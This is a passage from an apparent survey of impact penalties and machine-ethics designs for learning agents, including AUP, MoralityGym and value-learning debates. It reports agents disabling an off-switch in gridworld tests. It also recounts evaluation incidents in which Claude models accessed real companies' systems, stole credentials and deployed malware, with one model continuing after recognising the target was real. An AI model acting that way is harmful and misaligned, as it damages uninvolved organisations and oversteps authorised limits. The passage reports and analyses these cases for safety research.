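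The auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random reward functions, but five were enough in the box test. A random reward function gives some value to every state, so an action that makes many states unreachable is likely to reduce what the agent could earn from most of these functions.

The table shows whether each agent finished its task as well as it could while avoiding the side effect in the column heading.

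| Agent | Box in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting a rescued vase back | Blocking a pallet meant for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| AUP, no world model | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, perfect world model | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

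The off-switch shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that disables the switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch. But the shutdown comes a step later, so the agent also needs a model that predicts it. Turner and colleagues think relative reachability would pass every test if it used their baseline and also penalised gains. Krakovna and colleagues, however, point out that penalising gains also makes it harder for an agent to improve things.

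The test with the person is less reassuring than it looks. When the agent bumps into the person, she disappears from the grid, which changes the agent's prospects. The penalty comes from that change and does not depend on whether she is hurt.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, mention later work by Turner and others in which AUP worked well with a single auxiliary reward in SafeLife, a more complicated environment. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to AUP and describes *λ*, the weight on the penalty, as fixed for each implementation. This is awkward because the right value is hard to know in advance. In the 2019 tests, agents with small values of *λ* still caused side effects, while an agent with *λ* above 1 never finished its task. Finishing ended the episode and left the agent unable to earn any auxiliary reward, so it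 would have received a reward of 1 and a penalty of *λ*. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

Recent tests of side effects have also moved beyond grid worlds, as with the simulated farm in HarvestBench.

### Future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues gave a reason for preserving options, which is that somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Their agent earns a bonus for remaining able to do possible future tasks:

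bonus = *β* × sum over *i* of *F*(*i*) × *γ*^*N*(*i*)

*F*(*i*) is the probability of future task *i*, and *N*(*i*) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it. With a *γ* of 0.99, a task ten steps away is worth 0.90. The task of putting flowers in a vase is worth 0 if the agent has broken the vase. The agent receives the bonus when its current task ends, or a small share of it at each step before then.

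This bonus alone would encourage the agent to take away a customer's sushi, since a future task might need it. The researchers therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that does nothing from the start. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the idle agent could also have done it. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent gets no credit for saving it.

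The table shows the average number of unwanted actions per episode. In the two puzzles, the agent had to collect coins without getting boxes stuck.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
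| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A neural network that approximated it could handle the puzzle, but the agent still got about one box in three stuck, which made it much less reliable than it was with two boxes.

Comparing the agent with one that did nothing from the start solves the open-door problem, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home. But the same baseline led agents to put a rescued vase back on the belt, and the 2020 tests did not include that situation.

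A robot doesn't need a baseline if it knows what sort of tasks to expect. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot that has to clear a block out of the way. A short-sighted planner puts the block on a blue area that the next task needs, then has to move it again. A planner that estimates the extra work for later tasks puts the block somewhere else, which takes slightly more work now.

### Whose options count

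Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task bonus all measure what the agent itself can do. This works for the box in the corner, but it would be of little use for the hospital robot on route B. The robot can move its trolley in seconds, so blocking the fire door hardly affects its options, and neither does holding a lift or lying to a patient. The fusion design gives its owners new abilities, so a measure that counts only losses might score it as an improvement.

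Even a model that included fires might not help much. A fire would make some states unreachable, but the penalty would shrink in proportion to the tiny chance of a fire, and ten people would count only as part of the environment.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues measure the effect on others instead. When their agent finishes its task, it also gets a share of what others can expect to achieve afterwards:

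final reward = *α*(self) × own reward + *γ* × *α*(others) × sum over *V* of *P*(*V*) × *V*(final state)

Each *V* is a guess about how good a state would be for somebody, and *P*(*V*) is the probability that the guess is right. The researchers call the two *α* terms caring coefficients.

*Minimal machine morality* tests a version of this in a game where two agents each need the same key to build a box. An agent that cared only about itself left with the key and scored −24, while the other could not finish and scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the other's by 90, so it was worthwhile for any *α*(others) above 1/90, or about 0.011. When *α*(others) was above 1, the first agent let the other go first, which lowered its own score by 8 points and raised the other's by 8.

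Another test included a harm that a third agent would cause unless the acting agent prevented it. One agent had a garden on the shortest route to an exit and lost 20 points whenever anybody walked through it. An acting agent with no concern for the owner walked through, and one with a coefficient of 1 went around. With a coefficient of 10, the agent gave up 50 points to put up a fence, which kept out a third agent who would otherwise have crossed the garden.

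An agent that values other people's prospects may also go too far and rearrange the world to improve them. One variant therefore gives no credit for raising a person's prospects above their starting level. The agent could still harm one person and offset that harm by restoring someone else's losses. In some settings, it could avoid the penalty for harming others by never finishing its task.

The researchers supplied the values of the other agents, and they admit they have not worked out how to obtain realistic ones. They also note that different people's gains may not be on the same scale. The result for the patient who believes the robot's lie depends entirely on what *V* measures, and if it measures only how she feels, the lie counts as a benefit.

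Bussmann and colleagues, whose robot imagined itself in a cat's place, expect methods that consider others to complement general limits on an agent's impact. That seems right, because the two approaches fail in different situations. The fence-building agent needs to know who might get hurt, while an agent that preserves its options can avoid breaking a vase without knowing who owns it.

### Preferences in the state of the world

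People's surroundings contain some information about what they value. In 2019, Shah and colleagues proposed a method that uses this information to avoid side effects. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that people have already arranged the starting state to suit their preferences.

A simplified calculation shows how this could help on route B. Suppose that on its first day in a crowded hospital, a robot finds all ten fire doors clear. If nobody cared whether the doors were blocked, each might be clear with probability 0.6, and all ten with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.006. If people did care, each might be clear with probability 0.99, and all ten with probability 0.90. The observation is therefore about 150 times more likely if people care. If the robot started out undecided, it should now be more than 99% sure that people want the doors clear, even though it hasn't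 seen a fire and doesn't know what the doors are for.

The same reasoning could help with wrongs the victim never feels. Sealed envelopes, locked filing cabinets and curtains around beds are evidence that people value privacy.

The method fails if the starting state is a bad guide to what people want. A hospital's roof may be leaking, for example, but the staff probably don't want it to leak. Because the method treats the starting state as the standard, Krakovna and her co-authors expect an agent that uses it to interfere with ordinary changes, as in the sushi restaurant. The method also couldn't help with the fusion generator, because people have not arranged the world around a device that does not exist yet.

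Designers also have to tell the agent which features of the world to consider. Turner and colleagues add that the method assumes the correct reward is linear in those features, so each feature adds a fixed amount to the total. A blocked door would then be equally bad whether it was the only exit or one of six, unless the designers had included the number of exits in the feature.

### Asking people, or making a list

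An agent could also learn to predict which changes people would object to. One participant in a debate on the page *Low impact* defends this approach, arguing that an agent may learn which changes are big even if it cannot learn which are important. If 1% of big changes matter, it can treat every big change as having a 1% chance of mattering, and ask somebody or hold back. This should work at least as well as a hand-written formula for big changes.

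The opposing participant worries that people can't check enough. Ten checkers who each do 4 detailed and 40 quick checks a day can examine 440 items daily. If the agent ranks the catastrophic change 1,000th on its list of changes to check, nobody will look at it. A learned idea of "big change" might also fail in unexpected ways once the agent can make new kinds of plans. The hospital's fire risk supports this worry, because parking a trolley is a small change. An agent that flagged every parked trolley would overwhelm its checkers, but one that flagged only big changes would miss the trolley at the fire door.

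A proposed "conscience calculator" takes the opposite approach and lists the wrongs explicitly. It sorts them into two main levels, and no number of wrongs on the lower level, such as lying, can outweigh one on the upper level, such as murder. The lower level alone has 47 entries, including stealing, misleading people and wasting resources.

A list like this is better at catching wrongs that the victim never feels. The robot that calmed a patient with a lie would break a rule even if she was pleased. None of the impact measures would detect that wrong, and neither would a robot that learned from her reactions.

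The list is much less helpful on route B. Putting a person's life at minor risk and wasting time are both on the lower level, so the choice between a small chance of ten deaths and a two-minute delay depends on the weights within that level. The proposal leaves the formulas for those weights to future work and does not specify how large a risk is acceptable for a given benefit. Even a complete set of weights would not help a robot that did not know its trolley endangered anyone.

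### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

An agent can correctly predict the effects of its action on a computer system, know that such effects are wrong, and still do harm because it believes the system is not real. This happened in tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models were asked to break into fictional targets and told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

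Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. In four of these runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of the same name. It obtained passwords or similar credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

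Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that its plan would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if the internet were real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026, although that date was correct.

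The third model, an internal research version, also broke into a company's system. It later worked out that the system was real, and stopped.

A simple calculation shows how sure an agent ought to be before it relies on such a belief. Suppose an action gains 1 point in a simulation but does *H* points of harm if the world is real, and *p* is the probability that the world is real. The action is worthwhile only if

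(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × *H*, or *p* < 1 / (1 + *H*)

If the harm is 1,000 times as large as the gain, the agent should go ahead only when it is at least 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. The date is far too weak as evidence to justify that confidence, because any date after a model's training data ends could look suspicious.

Anthropic regards the incidents as more a failure of its testing arrangements than of the models' values. The models had false instructions, and Anthropic says it saw no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. This defence is reasonable for the early stages of each attack, but weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was a real company. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings. Only the newest model stopped, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions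 from three separate incidents.

By the time Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed anything, so an agent that waited for its victims to complain would have learned nothing from either of them.

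## Combining learned consequences with rules

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests learning agents with a scenario in which a trolley is about to kill five people. A robot beside the track can let it continue, pull a lever that sends it towards three other people, or push a bystander in front of it, which stops the trolley and kills only him. An agent that counts only deaths will push the bystander. Many people would refuse to, and designers who agree with them need to give the agent something besides a count of outcomes, usually rules.

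### What outcomes leave out

According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, but not to cause the same harm as a means to that good. If the robot pulls the lever, the three deaths are a side effect, because the lever would save the five just as well if the side track were empty. Pushing the bystander works only because the trolley hits him, so the harm to him is a means.

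People can have different intentions even when their actions have the same outcome. Suppose two nurses give dying patients the same dose of morphine, one to relieve pain and the other to kill. If both patients die, the records match. Someone who cares only about outcomes still has a reason to ask about intentions, because the second nurse would have tried again if the patient had survived.

Promises create duties that depend on the past. Suppose the hospital robot has promised to bring a patient her book at noon, but at noon another patient would enjoy a delivery slightly more. An agent that compares only what happens from noon onwards will break the promise. Its designers could count the first patient's disappointment as a harm, but that makes no difference if she is asleep and will never find out.

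Rights limit what anyone may do to a person for the benefit of others. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses his organs to save five people violates the patient's right to life, even though four fewer people die. People can also violate rights without making anyone worse off, for example by reading someone else's diary and telling nobody.

Fairness is partly a matter of outcomes. If two wards wait a total of 60 minutes a day for deliveries, an agent that only adds up minutes treats 30 minutes each the same as 60 minutes for one ward and none for the other. A designer can correct this by penalizing inequality. Unfair procedures are harder to penalize because a fair procedure can lead to the same outcome. If two equally ill patients need the last bed, a manager could toss a coin or give it to his friend, and the friend might get the bed either way.

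### Rules as summaries of experience

Consequentialists can reply that these rules do rest on outcomes, but on more of them than any one agent observes. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers explains roughly this way why stealing is wrong. A single theft from a rich shop may do little damage, but when theft is common, owners have to pay for locks and guards, and people no longer trust strangers enough to cooperate with them. A thief sees hardly any of this harm, but it is part of the reason for the rule against stealing.

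Rules that summarize the typical consequences of actions can help a learning agent avoid harms it would otherwise miss because they are delayed or spread over many people. The agent can also adopt a rule against stealing without first stealing anything. But a summary of typical consequences is a weak guide to unusual cases. If the agent is certain that nobody will ever discover a lie, the general damage done by lying gives it no reason to tell the truth this time. A rule can also last for centuries because it serves the people who enforce it, as the rules that upheld slavery did.

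### Following a rule in the wrong way

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that a machine can follow any stated rule in ways the person who wrote it would reject. They take their argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. A second rule added to explain the first would also need interpreting.

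Badea and Artus give an example from the early days of American football, when teams began to link arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charge down the field. No rule forbade this "flying wedge", but it was dangerous and made the game dull, so it had to be outlawed. The rulebook included nothing about skill or artistry, and people may not have realised how much they valued these until the wedge threatened them. If so, nobody could have listed them in advance. Badea and Artus also recall a case from Plato in which it would be wrong to follow the rule "always pay your debts", because a man has borrowed a knife from a friend who now demands it back in order to kill somebody.

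A more accurate world model would not solve this problem. Badea and Artus distinguish instrumental mistakes, which come from false beliefs about the world, from mistakes of intention, which come from the wrong goals or limits. Better predictions reduce the first kind but can help a machine find new ways around its rules. The danger grows with the machine's power to affect the world, so they recommend giving it no more power than its moral reasoning can handle.

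They also recommend giving the machine values, such as honesty, which rank above its practical goals. They see it as an advantage that values are even vaguer than rules, because this leaves the machine free to improvise. Some of the values, such as "being trusted", would depend on people's opinions. This seems risky, because a robot built to gain nurses' trust could learn to hide its mistakes. The argument also shows only that any rule can be misread. "Never enter the operating theatre" is much harder to misread than "do no harm".

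### Arvan's trilemma

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan considers three ways to settle what moral words mean to a machine and finds problems with all of them.

Programmers could give each word a strict definition. For example, they could define respect for people as never using physical force against anybody who is not using it. The machine then could not drag somebody off an unsafe bridge. Programmers could add exceptions, but people do not agree on what those should be.

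Programmers could instead let the machine choose among several meanings, but it might choose a harmful one. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer that must not allow humans to come to harm decides to enslave them to protect them. Arvan doubts that anyone can specify how much freedom of interpretation is enough but not too much.

Finally, the machine could learn meanings from human behaviour, but it would probably learn human failings too. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned racist language from its users within a day. Arvan also discusses GenEth, a program that derives principles from ethicists' judgements of particular cases. It agreed with five ethicists on 88% of 24 test questions, but he objects that the questions were easy, such as one with a bale of hay in the driver's lane. He adds that even 99% agreement would be unacceptable if the remaining 1% included something like enslaving humanity.

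Arvan's way out is to build machines that imagine different pasts and futures, as people do when they worry that they will regret a decision. He cites experiments in which people who were prompted to think about their futures became less inclined to lie and cheat. A machine with this ability and a wish to avoid regret would interpret moral words in six steps:

1. Estimate which of those around it want to avoid coercion, help one another and bargain fairly.
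2. Treat them as the moral community.
3. Work out which meanings of a word such as "harm" they accept, correcting for differences in bargaining power.
4. Choose the meaning in or near that range that best suits the situation.
5. Respond to the community's feedback.
6. Let its choice add to the evidence about which meanings are acceptable.

The hospital robot might learn in this way that nurses accept waking a patient for medicine but count waking her for a newspaper as a harm, so it would largely learn what "harm" means. However, the machine needs a standard of fair conduct in the first step, before it can tell whose opinions count. Arvan supplies one, based on four principles of fairness that he defends in a book. His account of conscience also relies on people's fear of punishment and guilt, so engineers would have to build in some substitute.

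### Limits on a learned policy

A simple way to combine learning with rules is to let the agent learn its task by trial and error but limit how much moral cost it may cause. It then looks for the policy with

the highest expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ *d*

The designer chooses the limit *d* and decides what counts as a cost. The agent learns which actions lead to costs and how to do its task without exceeding the limit. The limit holds no matter how large the task reward is, unlike a penalty subtracted from the reward.

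But the limit applies to an average. If the hospital robot may cause at most 0.1 falls per trip, it can use the busy corridor on half its trips, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the limit covers only falls, the robot can also block the fire door on every trip.

### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

Rosen and colleagues tested agents of this kind in 98 small grid worlds based on trolley problems. An agent can move, pull levers and push people, animals or other robots. It normally loses 1 point per step, gains 100 for reaching its goal and loses 100 if it gets hurt. These rewards include no penalty for harm to anyone else.

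A separate score measures how well the agent follows a "morality chain", a list of norms in strict order of priority. The weights come from the formula used in CORDA. If the smallest difference that counts is 0.01, the higher of two norms has a weight of 200 and the lower has a weight of 1. For the three options at the start of this section, the formula gives these scores:

| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm comes first | Score if minimising deaths comes first |
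|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The facts are the same in both columns, and reversing the order of the norms changes which action is best.

The team trained one agent on the task reward alone and another on the reward minus a weighted moral cost. Two more, called PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, used different methods to keep the cost below a limit. The table gives four of the paper's 14 average results, with a randomly acting agent for comparison.

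| Top priority and scenario | Task reward only | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Cost subtracted | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people harmed, one lever | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 | 0.297 |
| Fewest people harmed, complex switches | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 | 0.051 |
| No personal harm, push or lever | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 | 0.467 |
| No personal harm, with self-sacrifice possible | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 | 0.955 |

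The agent with the subtracted cost did best in all 14 cases. The random agent beat the agent trained only for the task in 12 cases, beat PPO-Lagrangian in 13 and beat CPO in two. The random agent probably scores well in the last row because it seldom pushes anybody. The agent trained only for the task protected itself well, which its reward encouraged, but protected people poorly.

The weighted sum from the earlier section on rewards did best, ahead of both methods that set explicit limits. But the cost it subtracted came from the same chain as the score, so this agent had trained on what the test measured. The results show that an agent can learn which actions satisfy a ranking of norms, such as which lever to pull and when, but the researchers supplied all the moral content. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent a dilemma between two equally strong norms.

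### Learning reasons from a judge

An agent can also learn the norms and their order. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design in which a judge tells the agent what it should have done and why. The agent turns each correction into a rule of the form "if this fact holds, do that". Before each action, the program works out which rules apply and removes every option that conflicts with them. The agent then chooses from the remaining options using a policy learned by reinforcement.

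In their example, a robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. If it walks into somebody on the bridge, that person falls into the water, and anyone in the water drowns unless the robot pulls them out in time.

Suppose the robot starts with no rules. It meets a person on the bridge, keeps going and knocks him into the water. The judge says it should have waited because someone was on the bridge, and the robot adds that rule. Later it ignores somebody who is drowning, and the judge says it should have rescued her because she was drowning. The robot now has two rules but no priority between them.

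One day a person is drowning on the far side while another blocks the bridge. The robot cannot step towards the drowning person while it waits, so it cannot obey both rules. It picks one at random and waits. The judge says that it should have gone to the rescue because someone was drowning. The robot already has this rule, so it only adds that rescuing takes priority over waiting. The next time this happens, it goes to the rescue, even though it will push the other person into the water.

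The robot can explain its choice by naming the fact and the rule that decided it, which an agent that only maximises a reward cannot do. It has also learned more of its morality than the MoralityGym agents did. But it learned from what the judge told it, not from seeing what happens to people in the water, so its morality can be no better than the judge's. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, such as when one judge puts rescuing first and another puts waiting first.

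Designers still have to supply labels for the facts, such as "person drowning", and specify which steps count as waiting or rescuing. With only the two labels in the example, the robot would treat five people on the bridge the same as one. The 2024 paper describes the design but does not test it.

### Fixed principles and learned facts

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose that people supply the ethical principles and the machine learns the facts needed to apply them. They don't have the machine learn the principles because they want to avoid deriving moral conclusions from facts alone.

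The machine evaluates action plans, each of which combines an action with the reasons for it. A plan has to pass three tests:

- Generalisation: the agent can rationally believe that its reasons would still hold if everybody with those reasons acted in the same way.
- Autonomy: the plan does not conflict with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent.
- Utility: no available plan that passes the other two tests has a higher expected total utility.

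Suppose someone plans to steal a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everybody with those reasons stole, shops would improve their security and he could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails the generalisation test. Similarly, an ambulance driver might plan to use the siren on every trip because it saves time, but if all ambulances did so, other drivers would ignore sirens. A machine could learn both facts by asking shopkeepers and drivers. Kuipers's account of stealing relies on similar facts, but a consequentialist counts the cost of security as part of what makes theft wrong, whereas Kim and colleagues use the improved security to show that the thief's reasons are inconsistent.

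The hospital robot's comforting lie about a surgeon also fails the generalisation test. If robots lied whenever lying would calm a patient, patients would stop believing them, and the lies would no longer calm anybody. The robot can reach this conclusion even if the patient never discovers the lie.

The autonomy test works less well for risks, because an action passes if everyone's plans could succeed together, however unlikely that is. In one example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking might cause a crash, but it might not, so it is compatible with the second driver's plans. Failing to brake would certainly interfere with the pedestrian's plans, so the first driver must brake. The hospital robot could therefore pass the test even if it took the busy corridor or blocked the fire door, because it is possible that nobody will fall and no fire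 will break out. Only the utility test would rule out these routes, and it would need the probabilities and weights used earlier.

In this design, the agent learns none of its basic moral principles, though it can learn particular conclusions that nobody programmed. The paper does not report an implementation. A designer has to make sure the machine states its reasons honestly. If its stated reason for lying is that this patient is asking about this surgeon today, the plan is so narrow that it may pass the generalisation test.

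### Absolute prohibitions

Some designers may want a prohibition that no benefit can outweigh. A finite penalty does not provide one, and an infinite penalty can leave the robot unable to choose between routes. If every route carries some chance of killing a patient, perhaps one in a billion, then every route has an infinite expected penalty.

The robot could instead minimise the probability of a death first and consider everything else only to break ties. It would then take a five-hour detour to reduce the risk by one in a trillion.

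A threshold is more practical, but what it forbids depends on what counts as one action. Suppose the robot may not do anything that has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing somebody. Each trip by route B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal fire, so each trip is allowed. Over a day of 20 trips, the chance is about 2 in 1,000, so a plan to use route B all day is forbidden. If the threshold applies to the whole day, the robot may use the route ten times but not eleven, although the eleventh trip is no more dangerous than the first.

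MoralityGym's chains are close to absolute but avoid some of these problems. Suppose not pushing anybody has a weight of 200 and saving people has a weight of 1. Raising the chance of pushing somebody by 0.001 then subtracts 0.2 from the weighted sum, while saving two of the five people on the track adds 0.4, so the agent should accept the extra risk. By setting the weights, the designer in effect chooses how small a risk must be before other things can outweigh it.

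An absolute ban works better if it covers what the agent aims at rather than every death it might cause. The robot could obey "never injure a patient as a means" with certainty and weigh the remaining risks by their expected harm. It could apply the ban by checking with its world model whether its plan would still work if the victim were absent. The plan to pull the lever would still work, but the plan to push the bystander would not. This test is rough, but it lets the agent use learned predictions to recognise a wrong that counting deaths would miss. The designers have to supply both the ban and the values the agent assigns to other harms.

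### Virtues instead of rules

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that rules work badly in ambiguous or changing situations and do not create lasting habits, while a single reward hides conflicts between values and is easy to game. They would rather train dispositions such as honesty and fairness, in keeping with virtue ethics.

Ghasemi and Crowley would therefore measure whether good conduct lasts when circumstances change. In a partner swap, researchers replace the other agents or people that the agent deals with. In an incentive flip, they change what the agent gains from behaving well. Suppose the hospital robot knocks down one patient in 1,000 trips while careful driving earns a bonus. If it knocks down 50 in 1,000 trips after researchers remove the bonus, it had learned to earn the bonus rather than to be careful. Ghasemi and Crowley also want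 researchers to report trade-offs between values separately instead of adding them up.

One training method they discuss rewards an agent for staying close to a template of virtuous behaviour:

objective = expected reward − *λ* × *L*

Here *L* is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the template's. Researchers tested the method in a game inspired by *Papers, Please*, in which the player inspects travellers at a border. As *λ* increased, the agent came to choose the honest action about as often as the template specified.

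Suppose the template is honest 90% of the time, the only alternative is a bribe worth *b* points, and *p* is the agent's probability of being honest. The objective is then *b*(1 − *p*) − *λ*(*p* − 0.9)², which is highest when

*p* = 0.9 − *b* / (2*λ*)

With a *λ* of 5 and a bribe worth 1 point, the agent is honest 80% of the time. If the bribe is worth 9 points, retraining makes it dishonest every time. So if the agent keeps learning, the method can fail the incentive test unless *λ* is high enough for the largest bribe the agent will be offered.

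A single template also does not account for circumstances, although the behaviour that counts as courageous or honest depends on the situation. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) suggests a different template for each state. This would allow for practical wisdom, the ability to judge how far to exercise a virtue in a given situation, but somebody would have to supply many more templates.

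Ghasemi and Crowley hope that agents can learn much of this by observing others, including people who are imperfect examples. Such an agent could learn more of its morality than most of the designs above, but what it learned would depend on whom it observed. Their proposed architecture also includes a fixed filter, which first removes actions that break non-negotiable safety rules. The system then chooses between a virtuous policy and one that maximises good outcomes. They present this as a research plan and have not tested it. If the filter contains the ban on harming people, the central part of a minimal morality is still a rule that somebody wrote, with the difficulties of interpretation that written rules bring.

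## Whether knowledge of the world can supply values

In every design described so far, people supplied the evaluation, through reward formulas, weights or collections of human judgements. A more ambitious project would let an agent learn what is good and bad from the world itself, as it learns how trolleys roll. If an old philosophical argument is right, this is impossible.

### From "is" to "ought"

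In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without warning, start saying how they ought to be. He thought that "ought" makes a new kind of claim, and that a writer should explain how it can follow from premises without an "ought". Suppose somebody argues that a trolley is blocking a fire door, that people could die behind it, and that the robot therefore ought to move it. The conclusion follows only with a further premise, such as "robots ought not to endanger people", which more facts about fires would not supply.

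The same gap appears in the hospital robot's arithmetic. With a fall counted as −100, the busy corridor scored −22 and the slow route −5. If a fall counts as 0, the corridor scores −2 and beats the slow route, and if a fall counts as +100, the corridor scores +18. The robot could not learn from any record of falls which value for a fall is right. A robot that started with no evaluation at all would score every route at 0, however much it learned.

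Hume also held that beliefs alone do not move people to act. Someone who knows that a stove is hot keeps her hand away because she doesn't want to get burnt. A machine could therefore fail to reach moral conclusions from the facts, or reach them and not be moved to act on them. A theory that solves one of these problems may not solve the other.

In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), the philosopher John Searle tried to derive what a person ought to do from facts alone. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." Jones has made a promise, so he has put himself under an obligation, so he ought to pay. Each step seems to follow from the meaning of the words. Critics reply that the argument relies on a rule that people ought to keep promises, which Searle has built into the meaning of "promise". A robot could learn this rule as a fact about people, and correctly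 predict that Smith will be angry if he gets nothing, without treating the rule as a reason to pay.

Hume's argument is compatible with a great deal of moral learning. It does not show that moral claims are false, and once an agent has one evaluative premise, facts can settle most practical questions. An agent that starts with "avoid trapping people" can learn about fire doors, laundry baskets and jammed lifts without anyone adding a new value for each.

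### Moral facts as facts about wellbeing

Moral naturalists think that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, so people can investigate them much as they investigate health. They need not claim that anyone can deduce "ought" from "is". Chemists found out by experiment that water is H₂O, which nobody could have deduced from the meaning of the word "water". Perhaps goodness is likewise the same thing as some pattern in the lives of creatures that can fare well or badly.

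The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that any such identification fails, because it always makes sense to ask whether something with the natural property is really good. The comparison with water weakens this argument, since people who understood the word could once ask whether water was really H₂O. But moral philosophers, unlike chemists, have no agreed way of settling their question.

Peter Railton gave a detailed naturalist account in *Moral Realism* (1986). In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew everything about his body and circumstances, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton takes this better-informed wish to show what is good for Lonnie, and the wish depends on ordinary facts about dehydration. Lonnie may also learn what is good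 for him without knowing any medicine, because if he happens to drink something clear and feels better, he will be more inclined to want it next time.

Railton extends the account from one person's good to morality by asking what would be rational from a social point of view, with everybody's interests counting equally. He describes a kind of feedback here too, in which a society that ignores a group's interests tends to produce discontent in that group, and the discontent can put pressure on the society's norms. This is far less reliable than the feedback Lonnie gets from his stomach, because a powerful group can suppress discontent for centuries, and animals and future people cannot revolt.

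In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Railton argues that artificial agents could learn to respond to ethically relevant features of situations, such as harm and cooperation, without first becoming full moral agents. This fits the evidence that young children distinguish hurting somebody from breaking a rule long before they have a theory of either.

If Railton is right, the hospital robot could learn moral facts. It could find out what patients would want if they were well informed, as a good nurse does, and might eventually do so better than the nurse. But Lonnie's learning works because he can feel ill, and his discomfort is an evaluation he has before he learns anything about drinks. The robot has no such starting point unless somebody builds one, and knowing what is good for patients need not make it care. Railton accepts a version of this, since he thinks a person can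 be morally required to do something that serves none of their existing aims. A selfish person could therefore understand the requirement and have no motive to comply.

### An agent that revises its own evaluation

In *Free agents* (2023), independent researcher Michele Campolo proposes building a starting point into an agent and letting the agent reason its way beyond it. Such an agent is free in its thinking, not necessarily in its actions, so even a chatbot that can only answer yes or no could be a free agent.

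Campolo objects that, in ordinary designs, an agent that perfectly obeys "do not harm any human" relies on its designer's understanding of good and bad instead of its own. He quotes the philosopher Mark Hunyadi, who calls such machines executors of pre-programmed rules and holds that the morality of an action lies in the grounds for it. Campolo's objection is to how the agent acquires its norms, so it applies even when the agent behaves faultlessly.

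The agent's world model is a graph. Each point stands for a state of the world, and an arrow labelled with an action leads from one state to another. As the agent explores, it adds points and arrows. The evaluation gives each point a number:

*f*: states → real numbers

The agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers but still explores. Its designer chooses the first version of *f*, which has the same role as pleasure and pain in a young animal.

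The agent also has mental actions, which change a private workspace instead of the outside world. In the toy version, a string of bits describes each state. One mental action copies part of the string into the workspace, another resets some bits to zero, and another adds 1. With enough time and memory, sequences of such actions can carry out any computation. The agent does not know at first what these actions are good for. It learns to use them because they help it plan and find better routes to the states it values. Campolo calls the resulting skill reasoning. From time to time the agent reasons about *f* itself and changes the numbers.

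Suppose the hospital robot's designer assigns −50 to states in which the robot is damaged and 0 to states in which a patient is injured. The robot might compare the two kinds of state, find no difference that justifies the gap, and change the patient's number to −50. Or it might conclude that its own damage is bad because it delays the medicine, that an injured patient delays nothing, and that 0 was correct. A robot that can compute anything can reach either conclusion, so the outcome depends on the habits of reasoning it has learned and the values it started with.

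### How a belief about value could change behaviour

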